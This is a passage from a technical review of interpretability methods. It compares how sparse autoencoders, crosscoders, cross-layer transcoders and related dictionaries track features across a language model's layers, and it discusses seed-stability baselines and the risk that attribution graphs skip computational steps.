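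Seed stability distinguishes trained and random models better than descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many descriptions still scored well. Stability may have fallen because a dictionary with 16,384 entries cannot give each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens its own feature, so the tokens that get one may differ between seeds.

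Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained transformer and made the dictionary partly random. In one version, they kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this restricted SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal SAE. Its feature descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the normal SAE's. On a test of editing facts by changing features, it scored 0.73 and the normal SAE scored 0.72.

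Such dictionaries would make a comparison between layers very misleading. With the same starting weights in both layers, nearly every feature would seem to persist at a similarity threshold of 0.3. With different starting weights, even two features that training had pulled as far as allowed towards the same target would typically have a similarity of only $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and almost no features would match at 0.7. Retraining with another seed would reveal the problem, but checking for good reconstruction and readable descriptions would not.

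Normal SAEs are further from random than this, and their reconstruction was better in every comparison that Korznikov and colleagues made. The seed studies also show that training can move features a long way, because two random directions start almost perpendicular and must move far to reach a similarity of 0.7.

### A ceiling and a floor for match rates

A match rate between layers is informative only when compared with a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is the match rate between two dictionaries for the same layer that differ only in their random seed. The floor is the match rate expected by chance.

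For the floor, suppose a dictionary has $m$ random directions in $n$ dimensions. The expected number with a cosine similarity of at least $t$ to a given direction is at most about $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$, a bound that Korznikov and colleagues also use. Setting this to one gives an estimate of the best match that chance would produce:

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

For a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, the highest similarity expected by chance is about 0.09 (a more exact calculation gives 0.08). For the GPT-2 small dictionaries, with 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.16. By this standard, even a similarity of 0.3 is far above chance.

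Real features are not spread evenly over all directions, which raises the similarity expected by chance. Cho and colleagues describe their threshold of 0.3 as three times the average similarity of random pairs, so that average is about 0.1 instead of zero. If all directions shared a component that gave every pair a similarity of 0.1, the best chance match in GPT-2 small would rise to about $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.16 \approx 0.25$, only slightly below the threshold.

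A more realistic baseline would use random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations, as some of Korznikov and colleagues' random dictionaries do. For measures of co-activation, one could shuffle a feature's activations among occurrences of the same token, so that any remaining correlation would be due to token identity alone.

To see how the ceiling works, suppose that 60% of features match between two layers and that 75% match between two seeds at the same layer. Let $q$ be the share of features that really continue, $c$ the ceiling and $f$ the floor. If a feature that continues is as likely to match as it would be in a retrained dictionary, the observed rate is

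$$M = q\,c + (1-q)\,f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{M-f}{c-f}.$$

With a floor of zero, $q = 0.60/0.75 = 80\%$. Of the 40% of features without a match, half would be missing because of training noise and only half because something changed between the layers. The estimate is more sensitive to the ceiling than to a small floor:

| Match rate between layers | Ceiling | Floor | Share that really continues |
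|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 0% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% | 5% | 79% |
| 60% | 85% | 0% | 71% |

The calculation assumes that whether a feature continues is independent of its seed stability. Suppose instead that half of the features always reappear after retraining and the other half reappear 50% of the time, which also gives a ceiling of 75%. If all the features in the first half continue, a match rate of 60% requires 40% of the second half to continue, and the true share of continuing features is 70%. If all the features in the second half continue, 70% of the first half must do so, and the true share is 85%. Without the independence assumption, the estimate of 80% therefore becomes a range of 70–85% in this example.

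A feature's stability across retraining could well be related to its persistence across layers, since stable features are more common and carry more of the reconstruction. One way to avoid assuming the two are independent is to count only features that reappear in at least 95% of retrained SAEs. Close to 100% of these would find a match if nothing changed between layers, so a missing match is much better evidence of change.

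The ceiling also has to use the same measure, threshold, dictionary width and L0 as the match rate between layers. Seed stability can differ between adjacent layers, so the ceiling is best measured in both. For dictionaries trained with a shared seed, such as Gemma Scope, a ceiling from different seeds may be too low, and the match rate between layers could exceed it.

### Controls in studies that compare layers

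Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to using a ceiling. They trained 21 SAEs for each layer of GPT-2 and checked which features had a match in the next layer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Stable features had a match much more often than unstable ones. But an unstable feature reappears in at most 5% of dictionaries even at its own layer, so it would rarely have a match in the next layer even if the model had changed nothing. The difference therefore doesn't show that the model preserves stable features better. The result for stable features is more informative, because training noise affects it much less.

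Other studies included partial controls. Cho and colleagues compared their matches with random pairs, which gives a kind of floor for the match rate, and Balagansky and colleagues compared theirs with features paired by index number. Neither control measures how many matches fail because of the seed. No published study appears to have corrected a match rate between layers using a ceiling, the match rate between SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds. Bloom's dictionaries and Gemma Scope include only one seed per layer, so the studies that rely on them would have had to train more SAEs to measure it.

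Published figures allow a rough estimate for GPT-2 small. Cho and colleagues found matches for 60–70% of features in the later layers at a threshold of 0.3. Among the ReLU SAEs in the table of SAE types, 81% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs at the stricter threshold of 0.7. The ceiling on the match rate must then be at least 78% for those SAEs, and is probably close to 100% at 0.3. If the ceiling is 78%, 10–23% of features really lack a match in the next layer, and if it is 100%, 30–40% do.

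If Bloom's wider dictionaries are about as stable, then seed noise is unlikely to explain most of the missing matches in GPT-2 small. The rest could come from computation in the model, but also from the rise in L0 with depth or the greater reconstruction error in later layers.

The rates that Balcells and colleagues report are harder to correct because they depend on a Pearson correlation threshold of 0.95. Two features from different seeds can have nearly the same direction but be active on somewhat different tokens, for example because of absorption. The ceiling for their measure could therefore be much lower than for cosine similarity.

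Measuring how much of the pattern is training noise would take little computing power. It would require four SAEs with the same L0, two trained from different seeds at each of two adjacent layers. Comparing the two SAEs at the same layer gives a ceiling on the match rate for that layer, and comparing SAEs across the layers gives four match rates. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE with 74,000 features on 500 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B's activations in about 12 hours on a single GPU, so training four would take about two days.

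## Duplicated features in circuit analysis

Circuit analysis tries to explain how a model gets from a particular prompt to a particular output. The result is usually a graph whose nodes are active features and whose edges measure how much one feature contributes to another. If every layer has its own dictionary, a feature that lasts for ten layers appears as ten nodes, and many of the edges only show that the feature is still present. Several newer kinds of dictionary reduce this duplication, but each builds in an assumption about what it means for a feature to continue.

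### Counting the copies

Many Gemma Scope dictionaries have an L0 close to 70, meaning that about 70 features are active per token. If 70 features are active at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, the circuit graph for a single token has 26 × 70 = 1,820 nodes. Each of the 25 pairs of adjacent layers can have 70 × 70 edges, for a total of up to 122,500. A 20-token prompt has 36,400 nodes, and attention adds edges between tokens.

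If a feature lasts five layers on average, roughly the range that SAE Match found in this model, only 1,820 / 5 = 364 of the nodes are distinct. The other 1,456 are copies, each with an edge from the copy before it.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example. Two features are present at five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third, which is present at the last three of those layers. Separate dictionaries for each layer need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe the model's three variables.

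Copies also make a graph fragile, because a trace stops at any layer whose dictionary lacks its copy of the feature, even if the information is still in the residual stream. Researchers could train separate dictionaries and merge the copies afterwards, but Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult because SAE training is partly random. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the underlying problem as each layer's dictionary relearning the same persistent feature.

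### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is one dictionary trained on several layers together. In its basic form, it adds up evidence from all the layers to give each feature a single activation, then uses that activation to rebuild every layer:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{enc}\,x_l + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat x_l = W^l_{dec}\,z + b^l_{dec}.$$

Each feature $i$ has a separate decoder direction $d^l_i$ for every layer, so its direction may change with depth. The loss is

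$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \|x_l - \hat x_l\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_l \|d^l_i\|.$$

The penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors. A feature with an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 at five layers has a penalty of 5, the same as the total for five separate features with one such vector each. Merging the copies therefore does not lower the penalty, but it frees four dictionary entries for something else.

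Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, which they attribute to redundancy between layers. But training a crosscoder with a given number of features takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with that many features each. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

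Most features in a random sample had decoder vectors that were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it. The decline was sometimes sudden but more often gradual, and many features had substantial decoder vectors at most or all layers. If the model regularly lost a variable and computed it again, we might expect some features to have two peaks. The prevalence of single peaks is therefore evidence against such gaps, but it is weak because a gap that occurs only in some contexts would not appear in the decoder weights.

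Feature directions were more stable than chance but drifted considerably, even between layers where the feature stayed strong. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that residual connections do not simply pass these features along. They also trained a crosscoder to read the stream before an MLP and rebuild both that stream and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups, found only in the stream, only in the output, or in both. On average, a shared feature's directions in the two places were only weakly similar. An MLP therefore seems to repeat many of the features it reads, but along different directions. This could explain some of the drift, because adding the repeated contribution to the original one would rotate the feature's direction in the stream, as with candidate B in the earlier matching example.

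The same experiment gives some evidence of real merging. One feature found only in the MLP's output was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were features for the individual words. Because the experiment used one dictionary for both the MLP's input and its output, a difference between dictionaries cannot explain this merge.

A crosscoder assumes that a feature is active on the same tokens at every layer, with fixed relative strengths. But the multi-layer SAE's features were often active at different layers on different tokens. If a variable forms at layer 3 in one text and at layer 8 in another, a crosscoder must either represent it with two features or reconstruct it with some error.

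### Shared and routed dictionaries

The multi-layer SAE instead assumes that a feature keeps the same direction at every layer. A router can reduce the duplication in such a dictionary by choosing only one layer for each input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, add up the residual stream vectors from the middle half of the layers, compute a score for each layer from the sum, and convert the scores to probabilities $p_l$. The shared SAE then receives only the vector from the layer with the highest probability, multiplied by that probability:

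$$x_{route} = p_{l^*}\,x_{l^*}, \qquad l^* = \arg\max_l p_l.$$

On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features, this method found 22.5% more interpretable features than the baseline SAEs, and its features scored 22.3% higher for interpretability. Choosing layers at random sometimes produced an even larger number of interpretable features, although that number fell faster as L0 increased. Some of the gain in number may therefore come just from training on several layers.

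Shi and colleagues found far fewer interpretable features with a crosscoder, but they had to write their own implementation, and they warn that their activation threshold may not suit it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against crosscoders.

Routing removes duplicate features because it describes each token at only one layer. For the same reason, it cannot show how a feature at one layer affects a feature at another, so it is better suited to finding and steering features than to circuit analysis.

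Kaneko and colleagues tested another kind of sharing, in which all layers use the same encoder but each has its own decoder. This method gave the weakest correspondence between adjacent layers among the eight they compared. They think a shared encoder has to trade off the different requirements of each layer. Giving features the same index at every layer is evidently not enough to make them correspond.

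### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

SAE features describe what a vector contains, but circuit analysis also requires knowing how one feature affects the next. An MLP is nonlinear, so an SAE feature's effect on a later one depends on what else is in the stream. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input. We can then calculate how much a feature contributes to the input of a later one.

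Transcoders with a separate dictionary for each layer still produce copies, because successive MLPs often amplify the same information. A cross-layer transcoder lets one feature write to many MLP outputs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the feature activations at layer $l$ and the predicted MLP output as

$$z^l = \text{JumpReLU}(W^l_{enc}\,x_l), \qquad \hat y_l = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l}_{dec}\,z^k.$$

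Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of each later layer. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

Replacing the MLPs with these predictions produces a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely token on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

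To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining errors back, so that the replacement reproduces the original activations exactly. They also hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their original values. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and an attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the possible outputs. For two features at the same token, and leaving out attention and normalisation, the edge from $s$ to $t$ is

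$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{l_s \le l < l_t} d^l_s \cdot e_t,$$

where $d^l_s$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $l$ and $e_t$ is the target's encoder row.

Suppose a layer 1 feature has an activation of 2, and its decoder vectors for layers 1, 2 and 3 have dot products of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with the encoder row of a layer 4 feature. A single edge with weight 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 2 represents the first feature's whole effect on the second. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph might need copies of the layer 1 feature at layers 2 and 3, and edges between the copies.

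Ameisen and colleagues compared the two kinds of transcoder with 10 million features each:

| Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | Separate transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from input to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit, based on how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens.

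Shorter paths may explain most of the difference in replacement scores. If errors account for a fixed share of the input at every step, the fraction of influence that traces back to the tokens should be about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ with the cross-layer transcoder and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ with separate transcoders. Both values are close to the measured scores. The cross-layer transcoder explains only slightly more of the input at each step (0.80 versus 0.78), but its paths have fewer steps (2.3 versus 3.7).

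In one prompt, the model had to name the country that corresponds to Copenhagen as Croatia does to Zagreb. With separate transcoders, the graph had a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features at layer 1.

Most of the reduction in graph size comes from pruning, which can be used with either kind of transcoder. Keeping only the nodes and edges that most influence the output cuts nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, while completeness falls by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes (completeness 0.87), and the default setting left 55 (completeness 0.70).

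Some duplication remains within a layer. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers grouped them by hand. This is a form of feature splitting, and sharing a dictionary across layers does not prevent it.

The graphs also show what information attention moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. This limits their use for studying re-derivation, where choosing which earlier tokens to attend to may be an important part of the computation.

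Separate transcoders may predict the model's behaviour about as well as cross-layer transcoders. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found very similar accuracy when either type replaced an image model's MLPs. Cross-layer transcoders also have many more decoder weights. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, though they found the method at least as cost-effective as separate transcoders.

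### The risk of skipping steps

A feature that writes directly to many later layers may replace either a chain of copies or a chain of different steps. Ameisen and colleagues point this out in their Copenhagen example. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this reinforcement. If it also occurs in the model itself, the graph is wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

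*Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* makes the fullest case that this is a systematic problem. Its main experiment uses a tiny network with known weights that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and the second layer combines them. With enough sparsity pressure, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It had learned eight first-layer features that worked as a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. A separate transcoder for the second layer did learn to combine the XORs.

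The sparsity penalty helps explain this result. Ameisen and colleagues join all of a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector and penalise its length:

$$\lambda \sum_l \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|d^l_i\|\,z^l_i\big),$$

where $d^l_i$ now stands for the joined vector. Five decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, whereas five separate features have a total length of 5. The tanh function flattens out at high values, which makes extra decoder vectors cheaper still. Once an early feature is active, writing to another layer costs less than activating a new feature there. This applies whether the early feature really persists or only predicts what later layers will compute.

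The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features at layer 0 as at later layers, while similarly trained separate transcoders had about the same number at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all direct contributions to the output came from features in layers 0 and 1 of a cross-layer transcoder, while those from separate transcoders were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

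Some concentration of features in early layers is expected even if the dictionary skips no steps. In the node-count example, merging the copies perfectly would leave 70 features at the first layer and 294 across the other 25 layers, or about 12 per layer. Transcoders describe MLP outputs instead of the whole stream, so their numbers could differ, but an uneven L0 alone is not enough to tell merged copies from skipped steps.

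A case study of the MIT software licence is more informative. When Gemma 2 2B continues the licence with "sell", the graph from separate transcoders includes a group of late features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new texts that contained such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect in a made-up licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its graph suggested that the model recalls the licence from memory. Since the verb features affect the model in other texts too, a graph without them probably omits a real step. However, this is only one prompt, and according to the article, the separate transcoders could be the ones that are wrong.

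One reader of the article suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than true and false, because an unfaithful circuit matters mainly if it makes wrong predictions in new situations. The reply was that this would be useful, but that two different algorithms can give the same answers on every input, as different ways of multiplying numbers do. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this transcoder had missed a feature. The reply was that the loss makes such omissions more likely, and that work on more cases was under way.

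One of the article's proposed fixes is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, as in the crosscoder loss. A third reader had tried this on Qwen 3, and it made little difference to how unevenly the active features were spread over layers. This is evidence against the joined penalty being the main cause of the uneven spread, but it does not show whether the transcoder still skipped steps. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would block the longest shortcuts but also break up features that really persist.

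Separate transcoders are not a perfect reference either. In an example from a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a transcoder for a network that computes absolute values can use a different mechanism from the network itself.

Cross-layer graphs predict some effects of interventions. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the effect of removing the first feature. When they perturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged increasingly over further layers. Edges that span many layers therefore need the most checking.

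A cross-layer transcoder could also hide re-derivation. Suppose a model computes a court-evidence variable at layer 8, loses it, and computes it again at layer 12. A single feature at layer 8 could write to the MLP outputs at both layers, and the graph would look the same as if the variable had been there throughout. Applying the removal test described earlier to the original model between layers 8 and 12 could distinguish these cases.

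### Residualized SAEs

Another way to avoid copies is to remove what an earlier layer already predicts and train the next dictionary on the rest. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, choose a few layers of a model and fit an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) from each chosen layer to the next. If $h_m$ is the stream at the $m$-th chosen layer, the SAE for the next chosen layer is trained on the residual

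$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m).$$

To rebuild the full vector, the method applies the map to the reconstruction of the previous chosen layer and adds the reconstructed residual:

$$\hat h_{m+1} = A_m \hat h_m + c_m + \hat r_{m+1}.$$

Suppose the residual stream at the first chosen layer has a component of 10 along some direction, and the map predicts a component of 9 along a slightly different direction at the next chosen layer. If the actual component there is 12, the second SAE only has to account for the remaining 3. A feature whose direction changes in a regular way between these layers therefore does not need a new copy in the second SAE.

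The main test used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, with 65,536 features per layer and between 40 and 320 of them active. The table compares the two methods.

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Residualized SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in the full vector | 0.823–0.902 | 0.780–0.864 |
| Average similarity of a decoder direction to its nearest neighbour, 80 active features | 0.222 | 0.189 |

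Although residualized SAEs explained less variance, they preserved the model's predictions better when each SAE received the original activations. With 320 active features, replacing all four layers gave a cross-entropy of 2.398, against 2.260 for the intact model, an increase of about 15% in perplexity.

When each SAE instead received activations already changed by the earlier replacements, residualized SAEs did worse than ordinary ones with few active features but better with 160 or 320. In Gemma 2 9B, residualized SAEs roughly halved the resulting increase in cross-entropy, but it was still 0.74–1.09, enough to double or triple the perplexity.

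Some of the residualized SAEs' improvement over ordinary SAEs could come from using more features. Their reconstruction of layer 18 also draws on the features active at layers 0, 6 and 12, so with 320 active features per layer it can use up to 1,280, compared with 320 for an ordinary SAE.

Residualized SAEs were also better at recognising a text's topic or other labels from a few features, especially when few features were active at once. They were mostly worse at removing an irrelevant association without damaging useful information, so Poduval and colleagues don't regard them as better for every purpose.

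The main limitation for studying persistence is the distance between the chosen layers. Because they are six layers apart, the map can remove the result of several intermediate steps if that result is roughly linear in the earlier vector. It can also remove a variable that was present at layer 6, disappeared at layer 8 and returned by layer 12. As with Activation Transport Operators, what the map cannot predict is not always new, because attention may have copied it from another token.

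### Sparse-to-sparse learning

Kaneko and colleagues train each layer's features to predict those of the next, which makes the copies easier to link without merging them. In the first of two training phases, 64 active features predict the next layer's vector. In the second, only 32 are active, and they predict the next layer's features.

To measure how sharply features correspond, they calculated the encoder-decoder coupling between every pair of features in adjacent layers, then the share of each feature's total coupling, ignoring sign, that went to its five strongest partners. They also measured how well a linear map could predict the next layer's feature inputs before TopK selects the active features. The table gives averages over eight models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters.

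| Method | Share of coupling with the five strongest partners | R² for the next layer's feature inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the stream unchanged | – | 0.323 |
| Learning a direct map between the two sets of features | 0.766 | 0.309 |
| Sparse-to-sparse learning | 0.537 | 0.587 |

For ordinary SAEs, the share ranged from about 0.20 to 0.24 and R² from about 0.29 to 0.33, depending on the model. Copying the stream gave about the same R², which suggests that much of the apparent correspondence between ordinary dictionaries comes from the similarity of the vectors themselves. Concentrated coupling can also be misleading, since the direct map had the highest share but almost the lowest R².

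The improvement did not come from the extra training. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers continued training another copy for just as long, but with the next layer's vector as the target. That copy's share was 0.314 and its R² was 0.374, compared with 0.545 and 0.600 for sparse-to-sparse learning.

A small check of the features' meanings also supported this result. One language model described 50 features from layer 17 and their strongest partners in the next layer, and another judged whether each pair expressed the same concept. It judged that 72% of pairs from sparse-to-sparse learning did, compared with 48% of pairs from an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and 2% of random pairs.

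The trained features also split, merged and faded. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it, and features for attributing statements merged into one. A feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor, as its strongest partner's share of its coupling fell from 0.17 to 0.07. Though only a few selected chains, these examples suggest that the training objective does not force every feature to persist.

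If training rewards features for corresponding across layers, their correspondence is weak evidence of one in the model itself, as Kaneko and colleagues partly acknowledge. In their steering tests, features trained this way had the largest effects in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. This supports using the features in practice, but steering cannot show that one feature produces the next.

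The small increase in error from alignment may be more informative about persistence. In GPT-2 Large, predicting the next layer's features instead of its vector raised the unexplained variance only from 13.7% to 14.2%. Apparently, some dictionaries describe the activations almost equally well but correspond much more closely across layers. Some mismatches between separately trained dictionaries may therefore result from a choice among similarly good descriptions, which is consistent with the evidence on seed dependence.

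### What each method assumes about persistence

| Method | What counts as the same feature | What it can hide or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | Nothing in advance; matching comes later | Continuity, when training noise gives the layers different features |
| Multi-layer or routed SAE | The same direction at different layers | Continuity, when a feature's direction drifts |
| Crosscoder | Activity on the same tokens, with fixed strengths at each layer | Differences between tokens in when a feature forms or ends |
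| Cross-layer transcoder | One activation that predicts several MLP outputs | Intermediate steps and re-derivation |
| Residualized SAE | Whatever an affine map predicts from the previous chosen layer | New computation that happens to be linearly predictable |
| Sparse-to-sparse learning | Features that predict each other in adjacent layers | Mismatches that training has removed |

The best choice depends on the purpose of the analysis. For a readable graph of one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder removes most of the repetition, and researchers can check its longest edges with interventions. A joint dictionary is a poor starting point for measuring how long features last, because its training objective biases the result. Separate dictionaries avoid this bias, but they produce many more nodes, and the matches between their features depend on the random seed.

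Researchers could also train both kinds of transcoder on the same layers and look for prompts where the cross-layer graph has one long edge but the separate graph has a chain. If the chain consists of near copies, the long edge is probably a fair summary. If the chain contains different features, as with Copenhagen and Denmark, researchers could remove the intermediate feature from the original model to check whether the model uses that step.
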